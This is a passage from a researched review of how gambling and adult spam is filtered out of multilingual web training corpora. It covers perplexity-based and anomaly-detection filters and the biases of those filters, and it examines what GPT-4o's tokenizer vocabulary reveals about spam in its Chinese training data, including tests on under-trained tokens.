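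Jansen and colleagues reversed the method. They trained the model only on adult pages and discarded text with *low* perplexity, since it resembled those pages. Adult pages use much the same phrases, whereas clean text can be about anything, so the scores should form two separate groups. That makes it easy to choose a cutoff.

With 23,702 English training pages, the method reached an F1 of 99% on test pages. In a web data file that had supplied some of the training pages, the model caught all 28 documents that OSCAR had labelled as adult, but it caught only 4 of 31 in a file that had supplied none. The cutoff was a perplexity of 13.5, which is extremely low for text a simple model has not seen, so many of the test pages were probably near copies of training pages. The model also flagged 1,225 other documents in the second file. Jansen and colleagues regard these as adult documents that OSCAR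 had not labelled, since about 1% of documents is a realistic total. The method can be used in any language, but they tested it only in English.

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, combine the two approaches. They trained a "good" model on scientific papers and textbooks and a "bad" one on tweets and spam messages. A page should have low perplexity under the good model and high perplexity under the bad one. To make the two comparable, they subtract the average for each model and divide by the standard deviation, giving *z*(good) and *z*(bad). The combined score, where lower is better, is

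0.7 × *z*(good) − 0.3 × *z*(bad)

As an invented example, suppose perplexity averages 500 under the good model, with a standard deviation of 200, and 800 under the bad model, with a standard deviation of 300.

| | Casino advertisement | Health leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under the good model | 400 | 440 |
| *z*(good) | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Perplexity under the bad model | 200 | 1,100 |
| *z*(bad) | −2.0 | +1.0 |
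| Combined score | +0.25 | −0.51 |

The good model alone gives the advertisement a better score than the leaflet, because the advertisement is politely written and uses ordinary words. The bad model was trained on many texts like the advertisement, so the combined score ranks the leaflet higher. With a cutoff of zero, the filter would keep the leaflet and drop the advertisement.

Kim and colleagues scored 211 million English documents and checked what share of the educational ones ranked in the top 30%. It was 55% for a model trained on Wikipedia, 71% for the good model alone and 82% for the good and bad models together. Adding the bad model raised the cost of processing a whole crawl from $1.42 to $2.50. One of the pages that only the pair removed was an advertisement for online roulette, but there is no figure for how much gambling text the pair removed overall. Hate speech worked less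 well than tweets or spam messages as training text for the bad model, probably because it is less like ordinary web text.

### Anomaly detection

An anomaly filter needs no examples of bad text, because it looks for documents that differ from the rest of the corpus. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *DCAD-2000*, used one on text in 2,282 languages. They describe each document with eight numbers:

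- its length in words
- how much it repeats characters
- how much it repeats words
- the share of special characters
- the share of very common words
- the share of words on a list of obscene and toxic terms
- the confidence of the language identification software
- its perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia in that language

An algorithm called an isolation forest then splits the documents at random, for example into those above and below some level of word repetition, and keeps splitting until each document is alone. An unusual document tends to end up alone after a few splits, while a typical one takes many. If *h* is the average number of splits for a document and *c* is the average to be expected for a sample of that size, the anomaly score is

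2^(−*h*/*c*)

For a sample of 256 documents, *c* is about 10.2. A document that takes 10.2 splits gets a score of 0.5, and one that takes four gets 0.76. The filter removes documents that score above a cutoff. It removed 7.69% of documents overall, many of them from datasets that other teams had already cleaned.

The method relies on most of the corpus being good. It should catch a page that repeats "slot" 715 times if such pages are rare, but not if they are common enough to be typical. When most of a corpus is junk, the filter may even remove the good text. Only about 1% of the "Zhuang" sentences that Caswell and colleagues crawled were in Zhuang, so the genuine sentences would be the anomalies in that corpus. A filter that removes 8% of the text would also leave most of the bad text in a corpus that is 90% bad.

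The filter has the least information to use for the languages most at risk. If a language has no Wikipedia model, Shen and colleagues give all its documents a perplexity of 500, so perplexity cannot separate its good documents from its bad ones. Wikipedia exists in only a few hundred languages, so this must apply to most of the 2,282 languages. Most of the 2,282 also lack lists of toxic words.

### Rules adjusted to each language

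Rule-based filters have a similar problem when developers set their limits automatically. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues set each language's repetition limit the same number of standard deviations from that language's average as the English limit is from the English average. They calculate the average from the crawl itself, so if a language's web pages are full of repetitive spam, both the average and the spread rise, and the limit becomes looser for a language that needs a stricter one.

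They also adjust the minimum confidence required of the language identification software for each language. This minimum is one standard deviation below the language's median confidence, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. In their experiments, Arabic and Russian did best with minimums above 0.8. Swahili did best at about 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of its documents.

For low-resource languages, Penedo and colleagues added a final filter to remove text in the wrong language. They listed words that are common in each language but rare in others, then counted the documents that contained none of the words on their language's list. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents failed this test, and the team removed them. A manual check of three languages found that the share of text in the right language rose by almost 30% in some cases, but the filter does not address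 gambling pages written in the right language.

Kargaran and colleagues trained their language identification software to recognise common kinds of junk. The training examples included garbled PDFs, image files read as text, and words with a space after every letter, the pattern that had filled the "Chechen" corpus. The pipeline also flags sentences in which more than half the words are repeats, which is one of the better defences against gambling spam. It ignores this flag for languages such as Chinese, Thai and Khmer, because software cannot easily count words in scripts that don't put spaces between them.

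### Models trained on filtered and unfiltered text

Several teams have tested their filters by training models on filtered and unfiltered text. Shen and colleagues continued training a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on raw text, on text filtered with fixed limits and on text filtered by anomaly detection. The table shows its scores on a set of language tasks, where 1 is perfect. The languages that gained most from anomaly detection come first.

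| Language | Raw text | Fixed limits | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Turkish | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Arabic | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Russian | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Hindi | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Thai | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Telugu | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Filtering helped in every language, although fixed limits did not help in Thai. Small differences in the table may not mean much, since the paper gives the Thai score for anomaly detection as 0.18 in one comparison and 0.21 in another.

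Penedo and colleagues trained larger models, with 1.5 billion parameters, in the same nine languages. Their filtering rules improved results in all nine, while the benefit of removing duplicates varied a lot. The full FineWeb2 dataset gave better results than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, but in some languages it did worse than a dataset that specialists had built for that language alone.

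The Thai experiments come closest to testing the removal of gambling text. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues cut a collection of Thai web pages from 202 million documents to 25 million, and a small model's score for generating Thai text rose from 3 to 11. They also filtered the Thai part of FineWeb2 from 35 million documents to 4.6 million, partly by removing pages they already had from another source. A model trained on the smaller set did about as well as one trained on the full set. Gambling pages that had survived the first round of cleaning therefore did little measurable harm to general ability, at least in a model with 124 million parameters.

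Yu and colleagues continued training a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on filtered and unfiltered samples from their five languages. Training on the filtered text led to lower perplexity and better results on school mathematics problems.

All four teams compared whole cleaning processes or general-purpose filters, so their results can't show how much of any improvement came from removing gambling or adult text. They measured general ability, so testing whether filtering reduces spam phrases in a model's output or makes its refusals more reliable requires other experiments.

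### Harmless text that filters remove

Stricter filters catch more spam but also delete more text that a model ought to learn from. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured this on English text for seven filters that developers have used or described. They found the names of real people in five samples of about 100,000 web documents each, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The table shows four of the seven filters, and its "post-colonial" category includes members of ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

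| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the profanity classifier removed text about women more often than text about men. Some of this was probably intended, because among Western women, the filters most often removed text about pornographic actors. A separate hate-speech list matched innocent phrases such as "married to". Removal rates showed no consistent pattern by origin. The word list removed text about post-colonial people less often than text about Western people of the same gender, while the hate-speech list removed it more often.

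The two similarity filters removed far more text but were not good at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia version deleted 15% of sentences but kept over 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. Developers therefore cannot rely on a quality filter to remove adult text, even though it may discard nearly half of a corpus.

Filters can remove health information because it uses the same words as harmful pages. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safer Pretraining* that a filter that looks for "self-harm" will also catch articles on preventing suicide. They sort pages into three groups: safe, harmful, and those that discuss a harmful subject responsibly, such as news reports and medical advice. In three web datasets, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were harmful and 3.4% to 10.6% discussed harmful subjects responsibly. A filter that removed every page on these subjects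 would probably delete more responsible pages than harmful ones.

The classifier HarmFormer is meant to distinguish harmful pages from pages that report on harmful content. For sexual content, it found 88% of harmful pages with a precision of 92%, and for self-harm both figures were 88%. For hate and violence, recall was 44% and precision 59%, largely because it failed to distinguish reports of hateful statements from the statements themselves. GPT-4o supplied the labels for this test, so these scores partly measure agreement with another model. Two of the three datasets behind HarmFormer are English, and gambling is not one of its categories.

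There is less evidence on dialects and mixed languages. Penedo and colleagues used word lists to filter out text in the wrong language. The lists were too strict for English-based pidgins, so the team kept rejected documents if their web addresses pointed to the language, for instance through a country's domain. Kargaran and colleagues remove documents in which at least 60% of lines appear to be in a different language from the whole document, and acknowledge that their dataset contains less mixed-language writing as a result. Many people who speak a minority language mix it with the majority one, so this rule may delete some of the most natural text available.

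Safety filtering and sorting by topic together reduced WanJuanSiLu from 0.7% of the raw data to 0.4%. They removed roughly a third to a half of the remaining text, although only about 4.5% of sampled documents had safety problems. Most of the deleted text was probably harmless, unless earlier steps had left an unusual concentration of harmful pages.

### Languages without a tested filter

Recent work tries to adapt English filters to other languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated about five million web pages in 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English classifiers. They then trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. Even a version trained only on English examples selected better training data for English and 20 other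 languages than FineWeb and FineWeb2 provide without such a classifier.

The evidence is weaker for smaller languages. In eight of the 21st to 100th largest languages, Sabolčec and colleagues checked whether the classifier scored artificial encyclopedia articles higher than ordinary web pages. For languages outside the top 100, they compared its scores with the assessments of three language models, which may handle those languages poorly.

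*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested a similar idea in Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish. Training on several languages together helped most in Spanish and Arabic. In French, keeping the best 15% of documents instead of the best 10% raised the model's score from 40.6% to 42.1%, so a limit that suits one language may be too strict for another. The paper also tested fluent but useless text as the bad examples, which might help filter out well-written casino pages.

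Both classifiers measure quality, and neither paper reports how much gambling or adult text they remove. The only accuracy figures for detecting gambling text are pooled across Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. There seem to be none for Indonesian, Azerbaijani, Khmer or Javanese, where betting phrases are among the most common in the corpora, or for minority languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur. Even for Chinese, there are only untested keyword lists. Jansen and colleagues suggest that OSCAR has enough pages labelled as adult to train their type of filter in 35 languages. For most other languages, someone would first have to collect examples of adult pages.

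## What tokenizer vocabularies reveal about training data

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot read samples of it as volunteers did with mC4 and OSCAR. But it does publish its tokenizers, and their vocabularies give indirect evidence about the text used to build them. Almost all the research on this evidence concerns Chinese.

### GPT-4o's longest Chinese tokens

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton University, extracted the 100 longest Chinese tokens from its vocabulary and posted them online. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common enough for everyday conversation. The rest were phrases from gambling and pornography, and the longest advertised free Japanese porn videos. Cai thought OpenAI might not have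 cleaned its Chinese data properly. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

GPT-4's older vocabulary did not have this problem. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that the longest Chinese tokens in that vocabulary were ordinary terms such as "life cycles" and "auto-generation".

*Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that crawlers collect so much Chinese spam because large companies control most of the valuable text from mainland China and forbid crawlers to copy it, while hundreds of thousands of Chinese-language gambling and adult sites outside the mainland are open to anyone. Some of the spam also appears on respectable websites. Google had indexed a search page of the US National Institutes of Health that displayed the name of a Chinese porn site, and MIT Technology Review found the same name in at least five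 of GPT-4o's tokens.

Cai's list makes the sample look worse than it was, because long tokens come from text that people repeat word for word. A follow-up article quoted by Language Log names two long tokens that were not spam, "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China". State media repeat these phrases verbatim, as casinos do their slogans. Ordinary conversation rarely contains the same ten characters twice, so even a large amount of it produces few long tokens. Language Log's post did not account for this and treated the spam phrases as 90% of the language used to train the model. A commenter replied that the figure describes neither the tokenizer's data nor the model's.

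### What counts as a polluted token

Zhang and colleagues went through the whole Chinese part of the vocabulary. They define a polluted Chinese token as one that encodes "undesirable, uncommon, or useless content" by the standards of mainstream Chinese, and they sort such tokens into five categories:

- adult content
- online gambling
- online games, meaning unofficial or unauthorised services
- online video, such as "watch online"
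- anomalous phrases, such as "leave something for the master"

The last two categories are rather broad, since "watch online" can appear on any video site.

Six experts with doctorates in subjects such as Chinese linguistics, sociology and computer science defined the categories, and six undergraduates helped them label the tokens. All twelve were native speakers. They needed a procedure for unclear cases because many of the phrases look innocent. "Green grass", for example, is the name of pornographic software. "Philippine Shenbo" is a gambling site, but *shenbo* can also mean applying for a doctorate, and mainstream Chinese internet services redirect searches for the phrase to pages about doctoral study in the Philippines.

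When labellers were unsure, they searched Google for the exact phrase and checked the first five results. If at least three were adult pages, they labelled the token as adult content, and the same rule applied to gambling. If the results were inconclusive, they labelled the token as anomalous. This procedure classifies a phrase by the pages it appears on, which makes sense when the aim is to learn about pages, but it also makes the labels depend on what Google showed in 2025, a year after GPT-4o's release. Labellers were told that there was no absolutely correct answer, and the paper does not report how often they agreed.

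The paper's abstract reports that more than 23% of "long" Chinese tokens are polluted, while its main results report 46.6%. Most of the difference comes from the minimum token length. The 46.6% figure covers tokens of three or more characters, while the 23% figure matches the data used to train the detector, which also includes two-character tokens.

| Tokens counted | Total | Polluted, all five categories | Adult or gambling only |
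|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more characters | about 1,660 | 773 (46.6%) | 678 (40.9%) |
| Two or more characters | 3,920 | 912 (23.3%) | 799 (20.4%) |

The total of 1,660 follows from the printed percentage. The abstract describes its 23% as "either porn or online gambling", although that figure includes all five categories. A screenshot of the labelling tool shows 2,618 two-character tokens and only 923 longer ones, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why 923 differs from 1,660. If 923 were the right total, 773 polluted tokens would be 84% of it. The count of 773 is therefore safer to quote than any of the percentages.

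Subtracting one row from the other leaves about 2,260 two-character tokens, of which 139 (6%) were polluted. The polluted share rises to 47% among longer tokens and over 90% among the 100 longest. One would expect this pattern if spam made up a modest part of the text but most of its verbatim repetition.

Even 773 overstates the number of different spam phrases, because the vocabulary also contains fragments of them, like "ingo" from "bingo". For example, GPT-4o's vocabulary has four entries for the five-character name of one Japanese adult performer, one for the full name and three for fragments of it.

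### Nine vocabularies compared

Some Chinese models have more than 28,000 Chinese tokens, too many for the team to label by hand, so Zhang and colleagues trained a detector. They fine-tuned GLM-4-32B, a Chinese language model, on four-fifths of the 3,920 labelled tokens from GPT-4o's vocabulary and kept the rest for validation. For each new token, the system fetches the top ten Google results and gives the model their titles, snippets and URLs, along with the category definitions. The model then assigns the token to a category. The search results matter because some tokens, such as "green grass", look harmless when read literally.

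The team applied the detector to other developers' vocabularies and compared the results with the experts' labels for GPT-4o. Twenty-three models share the nine vocabularies. The table counts tokens of three or more characters. The totals in the second column are approximate because they were calculated from the printed percentages.

| Vocabulary | Long Chinese tokens | Adult | Gambling | Other categories | All polluted |
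|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 1,660 | 219 | 459 | 95 | 773 |
| BLOOM | 7,000 | 8 | 0 | 110 | 118 |
| Qwen 2 to 3 | 4,800 | 1 | 13 | 34 | 48 |
| GLM-4 | 7,600 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10,000 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Llama 3 | 104 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| MiniCPM | 104 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | not given | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

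These totals understate how much OpenAI's newer vocabulary stands out, because many of the tokens the detector flagged in other vocabularies are harmless. The six "adult" tokens in DeepSeek's vocabulary include "sexual disease" and "sex life", and one of its "anomalous" tokens is the first four characters of Aristotle's name. The only token flagged in Gemma's is "of game". Qwen's vocabulary, though, contains some real gambling spam, including the phrase that occurred 67 times on the mC4 news page. The paper does not report the detector's accuracy on the held-out labelled tokens, so it is also unclear how many polluted tokens the detector missed.

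Zhang and colleagues suggest that the zero for GPT-4 may indicate a clean training corpus, but this inference seems weak. GPT-4's vocabulary has hardly any room for Chinese phrases, so it would contain few slogans whatever was in the data. It is half the size of GPT-4o's and splits Chinese into much shorter pieces. In an example from Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 splits a Chinese text into 12 tokens, while GPT-4o splits it into two.

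A clean vocabulary can also result from selection. Alibaba built Qwen's by adding common Chinese characters and words to GPT-4's vocabulary. For GLM-4, Zhipu AI learned the Chinese tokens separately and then merged them with GPT-4's vocabulary. DeepSeek built its tokenizer on 24 gigabytes of text, a sample small enough to clean with some care. These vocabularies are therefore weak evidence of how much gambling text the models were later trained on.

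### Estimating frequency from a token's number

A token's number is more informative than its presence because byte-pair encoding adds the most frequent strings first. Yang and colleagues list "Beijing racing", a gambling term, as number 13,492 out of about 200,000, while the polite Chinese word for "hello" is number 188,633. The gambling term must therefore have been much more common than the greeting in the tokenizer's sample.

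Zhang and colleagues tried to turn token numbers into actual frequencies. Their starting point is Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. They built tokenizers on public datasets, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted a curve to the results. If *i* is the token's number, its estimated frequency is

*F*(*i*) = e^*a* × *i*^*b*

where *a* and *b* come from the fit and *b* is negative. Suppose e^*a* is one billion and *b* is −1. Token number 1,000 would then occur a million times and token number 200,000 would occur 5,000 times. With the same *b*, "Beijing racing" would be about 14 times as frequent as "hello".

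Real tokens scatter widely around such a curve, so the team fitted three. Half the tokens lie below the middle curve, about 1% below the lower one and about 0.1% above the upper one. The outer curves are far apart, and the gap widens as token numbers rise. On the Pile, their values of *b* differ by 0.66, so the ratio of the upper estimate to the lower one grows by a factor of about 4.6 with every tenfold increase in the token number. Most of GPT-4o's long spam tokens have high numbers, where the method is least precise.

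The team also tested whether curves from one dataset work on another. They mixed Chinese web pages into four collections (the Pile, C4, Dolma and ROOTS) and measured how often the true frequency fell between the outer curves from a different collection. It did so at least 96% of the time for three of the collections, but only 60% to 69% of the time when they estimated frequencies in Dolma from the others. The ranges between the outer curves are wide, which makes high scores easier to achieve.

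To estimate how much of a corpus is polluted, the method adds up the text in all polluted tokens and divides it by the text in all Chinese tokens. With *S* for the size of a token in bytes, the share is

Σ(polluted) *F* × *S* / Σ(all Chinese) *F* × *S*

A Chinese character takes three bytes. A ten-character slogan that occurs 1,000 times therefore counts as much as a two-character word that occurs 5,000 times.

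The most important check used mC4, which is public, so the true figure can be counted. Zhang and colleagues trained a tokenizer on part of mC4, found the polluted tokens with their detector and estimated their frequencies with the average of the middle curves from the other four collections. The estimate was 3.13% of the Chinese text, which is the right order of magnitude but nearly 50% higher than the counted 2.14%. The method was less accurate for individual categories such as gambling, because a few very frequent phrases dominate them.

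The count is valuable on its own because few measurements of spam phrases in a Chinese corpus avoid relying on reading a small sample. It includes only the text of the phrases themselves, so the share of pages that contain at least one of them could be much higher.

### Pages about one performer

The paper's most striking claim is that pages about the Japanese performer make up around 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. The team chose her because the three fragments of her name in the vocabulary seem to occur in nothing else. The inference has two steps. Her full name is token number 185,946, and the formula converts this to 0.000085% of the Chinese text. The team then collected pages containing the name from Common Crawl, measured what share of their text the name takes up, and divided:

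0.000085% / (the name's share of those pages) = 0.5%

The paper does not state the divisor, but the other two figures imply 0.017%. At five characters per mention, a share this low would mean the name appears once in about 29,000 characters, so the average must come from very long pages, perhaps lists of thousands of video titles. If the pages in OpenAI's sample mentioned her more densely, the same token number would imply much less text.

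| One mention per | Name's share of the pages | Implied share of Chinese data |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 characters | 0.017% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 characters | 0.05% | 0.17% |
| 2,000 characters | 0.25% | 0.034% |
| 100 characters | 5% | 0.0017% |

Each of these densities could occur on some kind of page, yet the resulting estimates differ by a factor of 300. The 0.000085% figure is also uncertain because it comes from the middle curve at a token number where the range is wide.

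Zhang and colleagues tested the figure by adding pages about the performer to the Pile at a rate of 0.5% and training a new tokenizer. Her name became token number 181,497, close to the real 185,946, and the numbers for fragments of her name were also close to the real ones. Other rates gave clearly different numbers. The test shows that the calculation works for these pages, but not that OpenAI's sample contained similar ones, because both the estimate and the test rely on the density of the Common Crawl pages.

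The base of the percentage is also somewhat uncertain. The estimate refers to Chinese data, but in the test the pages apparently made up 0.5% of a mostly English collection. If Chinese text were 5% of a sample, pages making up 0.5% of the sample would be 10% of its Chinese text.

The paper also reports that the name occurs about 2.6 times as often as the polite "hello". Their token numbers differ by only 1.4%, so the formula gives them almost equal frequencies. The factor of 2.6 probably comes from comparing bytes, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two. It is still surprising that a performer's name was about as common as a greeting, though there is little reason to use a greeting on web pages other than forums and customer service pages.

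### Does a polluted token show that the model read spam?

All these estimates describe the text used to build the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues treat polluted tokens as a sign that the model's training data is also polluted. But OpenAI may have built the tokenizer from a raw crawl and removed the spam before training the model.

Sander Land, one of the researchers who studied under-trained tokens, told MIT Technology Review that the same filters should apply to the tokenizer's training data and the model's. This is hard because developers keep filtering out spam during the months it takes to train a model, while the vocabulary stays fixed.

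Carelessness could explain why a company would leave polluted tokens in its vocabulary. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a forum post about useless entries in vocabularies, notes that finding and removing them takes little effort, and cites the writer Gwern's view that the researchers were lazy. Leaving the tokens in also wastes little space. The 912 polluted tokens take up less than half a percent of GPT-4o's vocabulary, whereas replacing a trained model's vocabulary means retraining at least part of the model.

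OpenAI does filter training data without changing the vocabulary. The model card for its *gpt-oss* models, which inherited GPT-4o's vocabulary, describes a filter for harmful content in the pretraining data. But the filter focused on dangerous biological knowledge, and the description does not mention gambling or pornography.

The models' failures also do not settle whether spam was in their training data. GPT-4o and its successors often cannot explain or repeat polluted tokens, as one would expect if those tokens had never appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the spam was in the pretraining data, but that these tokens hardly appeared in later stages, where the examples are cleaner. As evidence, they point out that a polluted token in the input tends to produce related polluted tokens in the output, which suggests that the model has learned to associate these phrases.

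*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the published weights of the gpt-oss models to argue that GPT-5's training data contained phrases from adult websites. The phrases could have entered the data through blocklists of adult terms, which programmers publish with their code, rather than through the websites themselves.

The phrases may well have been present but rare in the model's training data, and rarer than the tokenizer's sample suggests. A filter that drops whole pages would remove the densest spam but leave a banner at the top of an ordinary news article. This would fit both the failures and the associations, and it would make 0.5% an overestimate for the model's training data even if it were right for the tokenizer's.

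A spam token can reduce the weight of spam in training. When a ten-character slogan is a single token, the model has one prediction to learn from, compared with perhaps five if the slogan were split up. A commenter on Language Log similarly described the condensed phrases as a partial success in minimising the effect of spam.

### Other languages

For languages other than Chinese, the evidence comes from informal looks at token lists. Deedy Das, an investor who speaks Hindi and Bengali, examined GPT-4o's longest tokens in both languages and found names such as "Narendra" and words for "university" and "international", but no spam. He told MIT Technology Review that websites in these languages are mostly news and attract few spammers. The absence of slogans among the tokens is weak support for his explanation, because both languages put spaces between words. Still, his explanation agrees with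 the HPLT audit, whose readers found no unnatural documents in Bengali.

Japanese is a better comparison because it also has no spaces between words. Henry Luo, a researcher in Hong Kong, found many ways of saying "thank you" among the longest Japanese tokens, according to the article that Language Log quotes. If Japanese gambling and adult pages had been as dominant in the sample as Chinese ones, their slogans should have appeared there too. The longest Russian tokens came from the language of government and public institutions, but they are weaker evidence about spam because Russian puts spaces between words.

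Luo's lists also contain errors, because he sorted the tokens with language identification software, which does badly on single words. Commenters noticed that it had classified "undergraduate" as German, and that the Italian list contained few Italian words but included *adipiscing*, from the filler Latin used in page layouts. Such mistakes mostly affect languages that share an alphabet, so they are less of a worry for Japanese or Korean.

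Reports about Korean tokens disagree. MIT Technology Review mentions an X user who found gambling and porn phrases about as common among Korean tokens as among Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues make the same point, but they cite the magazine's article rather than a separate observation. A Language Log commenter who looked at the longest Korean tokens called most of them mundane. Dozens were common verbs with formal endings, and others were English words spelled in Korean letters. Both accounts could be right if the spam is in the shorter tokens, but nobody in this exchange gave a count.

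Thai would be a more useful language to study. It is written without spaces between words, and Thai government websites have carried millions of gambling pages, so a tokenizer built on a raw crawl should contain Thai slogans. Neither Cai nor Zhang and colleagues examined Thai or Armenian. An Armenian word preceded the lottery phrase in the Codex log, but Armenian uses spaces, and a single Armenian word in a vocabulary would not be a sign of spam.

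The mismatch between a tokenizer's data and a model's data also affects words that are not spam. Abkhaz is a low-resource language of the Caucasus, yet GPT-4o's vocabulary, which GPT-5 shares, has a single token for a nine-letter Abkhaz word. Finke found that GPT-5 could not repeat the word and answered with one in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The Abkhaz word must have been fairly frequent in the tokenizer's sample, possibly because a few thousand pages used the same template, but the model seems to have hardly learned it.

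## Experiments with tokens that models barely learned

A model receives each token as a number, without its letters, and everything else it knows about the token comes from training. If it learned almost nothing about a token, it may be unable to copy, spell or explain it. This may explain why GPT-5 failed to repeat an Abkhaz word, even though copying a word doesn't require knowing the language.

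A glitch token is one that makes a model behave wrongly, whatever the cause. Many glitch tokens are under-trained, and some are also polluted, but a token can be any one of these without being the others.

### Why rare tokens are poorly learned

A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and uses it whenever the token appears in the input. Most models keep a second list for each token, which they use to predict when that token should come next. Both lists start as arbitrary numbers and become useful only through training.

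Training adjusts a token's input embedding based on the text only when that token appears. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. If each step removes 0.001% of an embedding and training takes 500,000 steps, the embedding of a token that never appears shrinks to less than 1% of its original size. The embeddings of common tokens shrink too, but training adjusts them again each time those tokens appear.

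Output embeddings change at every step, even for tokens that are absent from the text. Suppose *h* is the list of numbers that describes the model's current state and *p* is the probability it gives to some token. Training then changes that token's output embedding in proportion to

(*y* − *p*) × *h*

where *y* is 1 if the token really comes next and 0 if it doesn't. For a token that never comes next, *y* is always 0, so every step pushes its embedding away from the current state. All such tokens get similar pushes and end up pointing in a similar direction.

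Land and Bartolo use both effects to find under-trained tokens without seeing the training data. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, they look for unusually small input embeddings. If it uses the same list for both purposes, they compare each embedding *e* with *u*, the average embedding of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later. The measure is

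1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

and a value near zero means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

Land and Bartolo then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make any normal token the obvious continuation. They count a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

They could check the method on OLMo 7B, because its training data is public. The embeddings predicted how often each token had appeared in training, from tokens that never appeared to those that appeared billions of times. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, the model failed on 191, and 175 of these were in the suspicious 2%. (The paper's main table gives 178.)

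The method confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained in most models. Models that share a vocabulary can differ a lot in how many tokens they fail on. Gemma 2B failed on 3,161 of 5,117 suspicious tokens, while the larger Gemma 7B failed on only 800.

### Can models repeat and explain polluted tokens?

Zhang and colleagues gave ten OpenAI models two tasks in Chinese, repeating a token and explaining it. A repetition counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly. They used DeepSeek-V3 to grade the explanations because it is strong in Chinese and its vocabulary contains none of OpenAI's polluted tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

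| Model | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.0 | 54.2 | 88.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 | 35.4 | 84.8 | 31.2 |
| o3-mini | 89.6 | 33.1 | 89.0 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.1 | 60.3 | 81.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7 | 51.7 | 90.2 | 46.2 |

GPT-4-turbo is the oldest model in the table and the only one with the earlier vocabulary, in which Zhang and colleagues found no polluted tokens. It receives a gambling slogan as a series of short pieces that also occur in ordinary Chinese, so it can copy the slogan piece by piece even if it has never seen it before. GPT-4o receives the same slogan as a single token. The comparison suggests that GPT-4o's problem comes from its vocabulary, since not knowing about gambling sites shouldn't stop it from copying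 the characters.

The explanation test is harder to interpret, because explaining a phrase requires knowing it. GPT-4-turbo did 13.9 percentage points worse on the polluted phrases than on normal ones, so some of them are probably obscure. GPT-4o did 44.3 points worse. The difference of about 30 points suggests an effect of the vocabulary, although the two models also differ in their training data and in other ways.

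Repetition tests can mislead when a model does some other task instead. Land and Bartolo mention models so strongly biased towards English that they translate a word instead of repeating it. Such a bias can't explain much of GPT-4o's result, since GPT-4o repeated 96.0% of the normal Chinese tokens.

### What GPT-5 knows about its spam tokens

The Abkhaz word that GPT-5 could not repeat means "population", and the Malayalam word it gave instead apparently means "people". The model may therefore have learned roughly what the token means without learning how to write it, although a single answer could be a coincidence.

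Lennart Finke, who ran this test in 2025, found the word by examining the embeddings of the gpt-oss models, which share GPT-5's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo's reasoning implies that barely trained tokens should have small embeddings. Finke did find a group of very small embeddings, but among tokens with characters outside basic English text, many of the largest belonged to Chinese gambling and porn phrases or to Abkhaz words.

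It isn't clear why. Land and Bartolo note that some developers apply weight decay only to the embeddings of tokens in the current step's text. A token that was common early in training and then disappeared would then keep its large embedding while other tokens' embeddings kept shrinking. This explanation would fit Zhang and colleagues' view that the spam was in the pretraining data but not in later stages, though nobody seems to have tested the explanation.

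Finke's list also includes a Thai token meaning "today's football analysis" and a handful of others about football. These are only slight evidence of gambling text in Thai training data, since both betting sites and sports pages publish match previews.

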